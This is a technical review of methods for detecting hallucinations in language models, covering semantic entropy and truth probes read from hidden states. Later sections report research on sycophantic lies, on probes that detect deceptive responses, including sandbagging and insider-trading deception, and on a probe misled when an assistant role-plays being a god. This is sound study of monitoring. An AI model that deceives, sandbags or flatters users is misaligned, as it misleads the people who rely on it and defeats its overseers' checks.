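Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, so different wordings of the same claim do not count as disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined it and tested it more widely. Most later work starts from their version.

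Semantic entropy is designed to detect a type of error called confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary because it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might sometimes give the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Asking the question repeatedly reveals the uncertainty, even if each answer is worded confidently.

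### Calculating semantic entropy

The user samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, at a temperature of about 1 so that the answers can vary. A second model then compares the answers in pairs, and two go into the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a KRAS protein", but not the reverse, so those answers go into separate groups. The comparison includes the question because an answer like "Paris" makes no claim without it. To save work, the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

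Each group $C_i$ then needs a probability. The likelihood-weighted version adds up the likelihoods of the sampled answers in the group and divides by the total for all the samples:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}$$

Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised likelihoods for $p(s \mid x)$. The discrete version ignores token probabilities and counts answers. If $n_i$ of the $M$ samples fall into a group, then

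$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{n_i}{M}$$

Both versions end with the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

Suppose six of ten sampled answers share one meaning, three share another, and one has a third. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If all ten answers are different wordings of one meaning, the semantic entropy is zero, but the entropy over the strings is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

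Likelihood weighting changes the first example slightly. Suppose the six answers in the largest group each have a length-normalised likelihood of 0.5, the three in the next group 0.4, and the last answer 0.2. The group totals are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.2, so the shares are 68%, 27% and 5%, and the entropy falls to 0.76. Weighting reduces the influence of a rare answer sampled by chance.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that they assign almost the same probabilities to the groups on average. Semantic entropy therefore works about as well with access only to a model's text as with access to its weights.

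### The tests in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models: Llama 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and school mathematics (SVAMP). The models answered in one sentence, without the reference passages that come with some of the datasets, which would have made the questions too easy. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong.

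| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 model-dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. It needed no labelled answers, while P(True) had up to 20 in its prompt and the classifier was trained on labelled answers. The classifier was a simple version of other researchers' correctness probes, and it had only 400 training questions from each dataset.

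The test counted all wrong answers, including those a model gives consistently, which semantic entropy is not meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues infer from the high score that arbitrary errors made up a large part of these models' mistakes. The models date from 2023, and the mix of errors may change as models improve.

Grouping can also go wrong. When asked for the launch date of a television service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The algorithm put these answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although the extra detail probably didn't matter to the person asking. Questions with many right answers cause false alarms too. A model that names each of the seven continents equally often when asked to "name a continent" is always right, but its semantic entropy is 1.95 nats.

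Longer texts need more steps, because a paragraph makes many claims and a resampled paragraph may cover different ones. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. A model split the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which the researchers judged 45 false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each one three times. Each claim's score was the average entropy over its six questions, with the original claim included as a fourth answer to each. This score ranked false claims above true ones better than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The method took 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 per biography.

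### Results on newer models

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. With 32 samples per question, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.804 on TriviaQA, close to the *Nature* result. On open-ended questions from MMLU, which more often require reasoning, the mean fell to 0.663.

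Results for the same model vary between papers. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs on TriviaQA of 0.751 for Baidu's ERNIE 21B-A3B but only 0.696 for Qwen3 8B. The sampling, the entailment model and the marking of answers can all affect such figures. These models also have at most 21 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest open models.

McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how well they detected wrong answers from five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Both versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. Entropy over strings came third or fourth, which reverses the *Nature* result. Differences in models, questions and entailment checkers could each have contributed to the reversal. The leading scores were kernel language entropy, which uses a network of similarities among the answers, and two estimates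 of how many distinct meanings the model could produce. One of these estimates, EigV, was also among the best methods in Ou and colleagues' comparison. Disagreement among samples still helps detect errors, but the entropy formula may not be the best way to summarise it.

One weakness of the formula is that it treats all differences in meaning as equally large. If two models are asked how to cool a hot city, one might suggest street trees, parks and green roofs, while the other suggests trees, tax cuts and a new airport. Both give three meanings, but the first model's are closely related. In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) arrange the answers in a hierarchy so that related meanings add less uncertainty. They report that this detected errors better than semantic entropy in tests on 29 combinations of model and dataset. Their method also needs only text.

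In long answers, one false claim can make later ones harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write long factual answers and checked the claims against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims. Chakrabarti attributes the drop to the model continuing from its own error as if it were established. For example, after inventing a person's birthplace, a model might consistently name a school in that town. But the comparison covers only false claims. True claims late in an answer may also have lower entropy, so the drop does not measure how much worse the method becomes at separating true claims from false ones.

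### Errors that repeat

The model that learned the wrong opening year for the railway station would answer 1871 ten times out of ten, so its semantic entropy would be zero, the same as for a fact it had learned correctly. The entropy would also be zero for a sycophantic model that agreed every time with a user who thought grapefruit juice was safe with simvastatin. Farquhar acknowledged this limitation when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the *Nature* paper: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

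*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. It called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. The researchers built two test sets for each combination of model (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model) and question set (TriviaQA and the science set SciQ). The errors in one test set were all self-consistent, while those in the other all varied. Both sets had equal numbers of errors and right answers.

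| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's hidden state | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

The ranges cover the eight combinations of model and question set. The probes were trained on a different question set from the one used to test them.

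Semantic entropy fails here largely because of how the researchers chose the errors. If every error in a test set has zero entropy, no right answer can score as more certain than an error, and any right answer whose samples varied will score as less certain, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. (The few values slightly above 0.5 probably reflect fresh samples, some of which disagreed.) The other rows of the table are more informative because the selection did not force those methods to fail. Token probability, P(True) and the probe also did much worse on self-consistent errors, though the probe kept a useful signal.

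Tan, Sun and colleagues also counted both types of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and 10 of those errors are self-consistent. If a larger model gets 20 wrong and still has 10 self-consistent errors, their share rises from a quarter to a half, so semantic entropy would miss a larger fraction of its mistakes. Post-training that concentrates probability on a single answer could have the same effect in a model of any size.

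A second model can expose some of these errors, because different models often repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan, Sun and colleagues passed each answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states and combined the two scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in all eight combinations. The method requires the weights of both models and labelled answers for training. Someone with only text access could still compare the two models' answers.

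Ma, Pan and colleagues proposed a repair that uses only the original model. Their score, Semantic Energy, works with logits because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give exactly the same probabilities as 15, 13 and 11, but the second set has much lower energy. For a group $C_k$ among $n$ sampled answers, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens with logits $z_{i,t}$, the score is

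$$U(C_k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C_k} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \left(-z_{i,t}\right)$$

Lower energy means higher confidence, on the theory that models produce larger logits for material they have trained on heavily. Semantic Energy can therefore give two questions different scores even when all the samples for each question agree. Semantic entropy is always zero on such questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, while Semantic Energy reached 0.59 to 0.67 on Qwen3 8B and ERNIE 21B-A3B. Over all questions, Semantic Energy raised the AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points, for example from 0.696 to 0.748 for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA.

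That is a modest gain on the errors that matter most here, and the method's theoretical basis is weak. The usual training loss depends only on probabilities, so it does not fix the overall level of the logits. Ma, Pan and colleagues also compared their score only with semantic entropy. Ordinary token probability would break some of the same ties, so their results do not show how much the logit level adds. The method needs more than grey-box access, because the logprobs that APIs return no longer contain that level.

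### From entropy to a probability

Semantic entropy assigns one score to all ten samples, so a lone answer that contradicts the other nine gets the same score as they do. The score is therefore not the probability that a particular answer is right.

Putting the score on a scale from 0 to 1 does not solve this. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, divide the discrete entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from 1, which for ten answers gives

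$$1 - \frac{\text{SE}}{\ln 10}$$

The 6–3–1 split scores 0.61. A 5–5 split between two incompatible answers scores 0.70, although an answer picked at random from those ten has at most a 50% chance of being right. The score also ranks the 5–5 split as more certain, even though its largest group holds 50% of the answers, compared with 60% in the 6–3–1 split. Unlike the score, that share estimates a probability, and Nakkiran and colleagues used such shares in their calibration tests.

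Results from Ma, Pan and colleagues show that accuracy at the same entropy can vary widely between models and sets of questions. They report the area under the precision-recall curve for questions on which all the samples agreed, which means the entropy was zero. When every answer has the same score, that area equals the share of right answers. The reported values therefore imply that Qwen3 8B was right about 56% of the time on a set of Chinese questions and 75% on TriviaQA, while ERNIE 21B-A3B was right 77% and 86% of the time.

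A mapping from entropy to accuracy, which requires labelled answers, may therefore fail on new questions. A mapping fitted to Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA would turn an entropy of zero into 75% confidence, about 19 percentage points too high for the Chinese questions. Even a mapping fitted to the right questions would give every unanimous answer the same probability. Farquhar, McCabe, Phillips and their colleagues all tested how well semantic entropy ranks answers, so their results don't establish how well calibrated it is.

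### Sampling error and cost

Ten samples often miss some of the meanings a model could produce, which makes the measured entropy too low. Suppose a model gives one meaning 70% of the time and six others 5% each. The true entropy is 1.15 nats, but ten samples miss between three and four of the rarer meanings on average, and the average discrete estimate is 0.84 nats. Small samples can also hide disagreement completely. If a model gives one meaning 90% of the time, all ten samples will match in 35% of sets.

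McCabe and colleagues confirmed the underestimate by comparing ten-sample estimates with entropy from 100 samples. The likelihood-weighted version had the same bias, because token probabilities for observed answers do not reveal meanings that never appeared. Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $k$ meanings appear in $n$ samples and $f_1$ of them appear only once, an estimate of the total number of meanings is

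$$\hat{S} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

For the 6–3–1 split this gives 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3 meanings. McCabe and colleagues take the larger of this estimate and EigV, or EigV alone when every answer has a different meaning and the formula would divide by zero. They then multiply each group's share $\hat{p}_i$ by $c = k/\hat{S}$ to leave room for unseen meanings, and compute

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{c\hat{p}_i \ln(c\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - c\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

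The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability appears at least once in $n$ samples. Dividing by it gives more weight to the rare meanings that do appear, to account for those that don't. If EigV is no larger than 3.3, the correction raises the entropy estimate in the 6–3–1 example from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats.

| Questions | Mean squared error, usual estimate | Mean squared error, corrected |
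|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.09–0.68 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge) | 0.18–1.43 | 0.12–0.75 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.64–2.04 | 0.69–0.83 |

The ranges cover the five models, and the correction helped every model on every set. It also improved the detection of wrong answers, raising discrete semantic entropy to fourth or fifth among the eleven scores. But it can't fix self-consistent errors, because the formula returns zero when all ten answers have the same meaning.

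Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Ten answers require about ten times as much generation as one, and a reasoning model produces a full reasoning trace for each. Grouping ten answers takes between 9 and 45 pairwise comparisons, each in both directions.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by stopping sampling early on easy questions. The method starts with a few samples and maintains a probability distribution over both the number of meanings and the probability of each. It keeps sampling until the variance of the resulting entropy estimate falls below a chosen threshold. To find new meanings faster, it takes an existing answer, replaces an important token with one of the model's likely alternatives, and has the model complete the answer from there. It weights these answers to correct for the altered sampling.

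When few samples were available, this method needed about half as many as existing methods to detect errors similarly well. With equal numbers of samples, it improved AUROC by 12.6% on average. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* had earlier reported a similar reduction with a Bayesian method, which used 53% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues had.

Token probabilities are more useful in Sun and colleagues' method than in ordinary semantic entropy. If the exact answer "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, all answers meaning Paris must have a combined probability of at least 0.5, even if only one of them has appeared. The method also requires seeing alternative tokens and forcing the model to continue from a chosen one. Anyone running the weights can do this, but API customers can do it only if the provider allows it.

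### Predicting entropy from one hidden state

A user with access to hidden states can avoid repeated sampling after an initial training stage. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, using the cut-off that made the values within each class as similar as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from a single hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing which answers are right, so any collection of suitable questions will do.

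The probe can read the hidden state at the end of the answer, or at the end of the question before the model has written anything. Reading it at the end of the question would let a system look up documents or decline to answer before generating a reply. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes generalised better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness, but detected errors less well than full sampling.

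Phillips and colleagues compared this approach with sampling on their seven newer models. They also trained a small student network, with about 600,000 to 10 million parameters, to predict the whole distribution of answers from the last hidden state of the question. To train it, they sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions and used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector representing its meaning. The student learned to predict the distribution of those vectors, and they used the spread of its prediction as the uncertainty score.

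| Method | Answers sampled per new question | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Spread of sampled answer vectors | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Student network | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The probe kept most of the signal with almost no extra computation per question. The student roughly matched the vector spread it had learned from, but that spread was a weaker measure than semantic entropy on both datasets, and the simpler probe did better than the student. However, the student can also score a particular answer by how well it fits the predicted distribution, which is not possible with a single entropy value. A probe trained directly on correctness reached 0.771 on TriviaQA and 0.679 on MMLU, so correctness labels were worth using on these models when available.

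A semantic entropy probe also learns the weaknesses of semantic entropy, the measure it is trained to predict. If the railway question were in the training set, it would be labelled "low entropy" because all ten answers were 1871, and the probe would learn to treat that error as a confident answer.

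## Truth probes: reading whether a statement is true

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and estimates whether the statement the model has just processed is true. It might catch a falsehood that the model writes every time, because it does not rely on disagreement among samples. It could do so only when the text contradicts information the model has, as when the model agrees that grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin. It would not catch an error in that information, such as the wrong opening year for the railway station.

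### Building a probe

Researchers start with statements that are clearly true or clearly false, with about half of each. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". For the false city statements, they chose wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

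The model then processes each statement, and the researchers record one hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The token has to come late enough for its hidden state to reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark found suitable tokens by swapping hidden states. They asked Llama 2 13B to judge the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replacing one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Swaps at the last word and the full stop pushed the verdict from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", so they trained their probes on the hidden state at the full stop.

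The simplest probe takes the average hidden state of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Researchers call $\theta$ a truth direction. To score a new statement, they subtract the overall mean from its hidden state to get $x$, and compute

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the true statements averaged (2, 1) and the false ones (−2, −1). Then $\theta$ is (4, 2). A new statement with hidden state (1, −1) scores 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88.

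Logistic regression uses the same kind of formula but searches for the weights that best fit the labels. If the second number also reflects sentence length, and so varies widely among true statements, logistic regression would give it less weight. That reduces mistakes on similar statements, but it also turns the probe away from the direction along which the model may represent truth. In the larger models, Marks and Tegmark found the two types of probe about equally accurate, but the probes' directions had different effects when the researchers added them to the hidden states of false statements. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the difference of means scored 0.85 in Llama 2 13B and logistic regression scored 0.33.

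The last step is to test the probe on other subjects, because a probe that works on new sentences about cities may have learned something that applies only to cities.

Much of this research began with Azaria and Mitchell (2023). They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, from animals to inventions, and trained small neural networks on hidden states from OPT 6.7B, an early open model from Meta. They trained on five subjects at a time and tested on the sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B and also got good results, with accuracies from 69% to 97%.

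Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on statements negated with the word "not". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%. A probe that rates both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true may be detecting that the words are associated.

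### Training without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds a direction without being told which statements are true. It uses pairs made of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. If the model represents one as true, it should represent the other as false, so the probe's two outputs should add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would meet that condition, so a second term penalises indecision:

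$$L = \bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\bigr\}^2$$

The CCS loss is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. It therefore rewards extreme outputs even when the model is unsure, so a CCS score gives a true-or-false classification rather than a calibrated probability.

Levinstein and Herrmann report that Burns and colleagues' probes often reached more than 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model Burns and colleagues tested that has the decoder-only design of current chatbots. Levinstein and Herrmann's own CCS probes on LLaMA 30B reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. The probe had met both conditions by detecting the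 word "not". Burns and colleagues had rescaled the hidden states to prevent this, but that did not work here.

CCS probes don't always fail this way. Marks and Tegmark trained them on similar pairs from the larger Llama 2 models, and the probes transferred to other subjects about as well as probes trained with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that logical consistency alone cannot single out truth, because other properties also fit the conditions. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" add up to 1, as do the probabilities for any other property and its negation.

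### Truth directions and model size

Marks and Tegmark compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, the hidden states mostly grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". The 13B model's hidden states separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two types of statement, so a probe trained on "larger" statements would label "smaller" statements backwards. In the 70B model, one direction separated true from false for both types. Probes on the 13B and 70B models also transferred better between topics, and those trained on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations.

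These directions measured more than how likely the text was. In the 70B model, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89 on negated translations, because a model assigns a high probability to the correct translation even after "does not mean". Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a truth direction forms. True statements tend to appear in texts with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so representing which kind of text it is processing helps a model predict later words. Their one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later began to separate true statements from false ones.

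The truth signal becomes less general as models shrink, which is a problem for the idea that a small open model could make up for its weakness with better internal signals. The Llama 2 results probably overstate this problem for current small models, though. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using plain statements about cities. In the middle layers, these probes also worked on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell's method had failed that test on a model four times the size.

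The choice of layer matters a great deal. In layers 4 to 10 of the same model, Poulis and colleagues found that the city probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. From layer 8, the same probes were almost perfect on ordinary city statements, so a researcher who tested only those would have missed the failure in layers 8 to 10. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the hidden states, and a direction unaffected by negation explained 9%. The shares were equal at layer 12, and in later layers the direction unaffected by negation explained more.

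Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder. Their probes were almost perfect on single facts, negations and pairs of facts. Even a probe trained on the task reached only about 0.75 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. A probe trained on the two-city version scored about 0.6 on the five-city version. In arithmetic, a probe trained on expressions with two operations scored about 0.65 on expressions with three.

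The limit may come from the model as much as from the probe. A model with 8 billion parameters may not have finished counting by the end of the sentence, and a probe cannot detect whether a statement is true if the model hasn't computed that yet. Either way, the method is weakest on statements that have to be worked out rather than recalled, which include much practical advice.

Wording also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the direction had little similarity to the one for the bare statement, and probes trained without the question often did much worse when it was present. But with the question, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts. Neither wording helped with the counting tasks. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

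### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how widely a single truth direction applies. They trained logistic regression probes on the average hidden state in layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, using statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a fiction, or as ethical judgements. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four.

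Two further datasets contained other kinds of lies. For sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions. They then repeated the questions with a short biography of the user, who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer, and counted a switch to that answer as a lie. For expectation-inverted lies, they put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before ordinary statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because these broke the instruction.

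| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five kinds of truth, 70B chat model | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies, 70B chat model | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| Ordinary truths, 70B and 8B base models | Sycophantic lies | 0.74 |
| Ordinary truths, 70B chat model | Sycophantic lies | 0.62 |
| Ordinary truths, 8B chat model | Sycophantic lies | 0.59 |

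A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, and that training on one kind of truth does not find it.

The labels make both failures harder to interpret. A probe that reads plain factual truth should score near 0 on the expectation-inverted set, because true statements are labeled as lies there. The joint probe has to rate true statements as honest almost everywhere but as dishonest in that set, so it can't be reading plain factual truth. It may be closer to measuring whether the text does what the context calls for. In the sycophancy case, some of the switches may be honest responses to the user's claimed expertise, and a probe that rated the new answer as true would then be reading the model correctly.

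In chat models, a probe trained on facts gives little warning that the model is only agreeing with the user. The hidden states do contain a usable signal, since probes trained on sycophantic answers detected other sycophantic answers well, but finding it takes labelled examples of sycophancy. Ying and colleagues caution that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

The comparison with base models suggests that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic answers away from those of other falsehoods. Qwen2.5 models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift could explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the experiment shows only that the two changes occur together.

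The angle between two probes helps to explain when transfer works. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all dimensions equally, although hidden states vary mostly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 available. Ying and colleagues instead weighted the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

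Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the first number in the hidden states has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.01, weighting the similarity by variance raises it to about 0.83, because the second number varies too little to change either probe's output much. The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. But it requires a probe trained on the target dataset, so it can't be used to predict performance on a type of lie that nobody has labelled.

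Ying and colleagues separated general truth directions from dataset-specific ones by training a probe on all the datasets, removing its direction from the hidden states, and training again on what was left. The first general direction was at least 85% accurate on every dataset. After removing several shared directions, they still found directions that worked well on a single dataset and near chance on the rest. The same hidden states therefore contain both kinds of direction, so evidence for a general truth direction is compatible with evidence for separate ones.

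They also tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They added each direction to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one dataset raised the log of the ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These are small effects, equivalent to multiplying the ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one, so the method reinforced right answers without correcting wrong ones. The factual questions also suited the fact-based directions, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more than the general one did. Evidently, a direction that detects falsehoods well can still be poor at changing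 answers.

### Choosing components that transfer

Restricting what a probe can use might help if general information is present but ordinary training misses it. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop paper. Their probes detect deceptive responses, a broader target than false statements. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and two insider-trading tasks, one where the model reports on a trade and one where it is asked to confirm what it did.

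They found the 100 directions along which the training data's hidden states vary most (the top principal components), then trained probes on subsets of them.

| Components used | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15, chosen using labels from the target task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The figures are AUROCs. The bottom row shows that a probe trained only on role-playing can detect other kinds of deception well with the right components. Yoo and Skapars chose them by testing on labelled examples from the target task, which a user facing a new kind of deception would not have. Using the components with the most weight in the original probe worked no better than using the full hidden state.

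For the middle row, they gave a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked whether the contrast seemed likely to hold elsewhere. This method needed no target labels and closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. On the other insider-trading task, the full hidden state already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one training set.

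### From separating statements to believing them

We can say that a model believes the statements its truth probe scores as true only if the probe tracks truth itself, rather than something that coincides with it in the training data, and does so across subjects and contexts. The model must also use the same information when it writes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four similar requirements, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence (rewordings get the same score and negations the opposite one), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model.

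A probe can achieve high accuracy by tracking common belief instead of truth. Suppose the two agree in 990 of 1,000 training statements, and the other 10 are popular misconceptions. A probe that tracks common belief would get 99% of the training statements right, but it would get everything wrong on a test made up entirely of misconceptions. Labels can also favor such a probe. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann point out is not clearly true.

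Researchers can rule out this confusion by adding correctly labeled misconceptions to the training data. But they can label only settled questions, and on those, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate truth from such properties with their statements. The difference would show up on disputed or obscure questions, where a user would most want a probe.

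Fiction raises a different problem. Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and probes trained on empirical facts ranked such statements above false ones about the same stories. Taken literally, neither kind of statement is true, because Frodo never existed. If the sentence is short for "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", it states a fact about a book, and the probes rank such statements correctly. But the result fits equally well with probes that track whether a statement agrees with its source, regardless of whether that source is reliable.

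The distinction matters when the model itself takes on a role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B and then told the model it was "opposite day". After a few examples of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as true. Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data fixed that case. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's scores for basic science questions hardly changed, but it again got true and false backwards on questions related to the conversation. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it as a story.

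Beliefs may change during a conversation, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable they need to be. But a script in which an assistant claims to be a god is poor evidence for that claim. Either the model's beliefs changed for bad reasons, or the probe was measuring what the current character would assert. In both cases, someone using the probe to check a long conversation would get false assurance about the topic on which the conversation had gone wrong.

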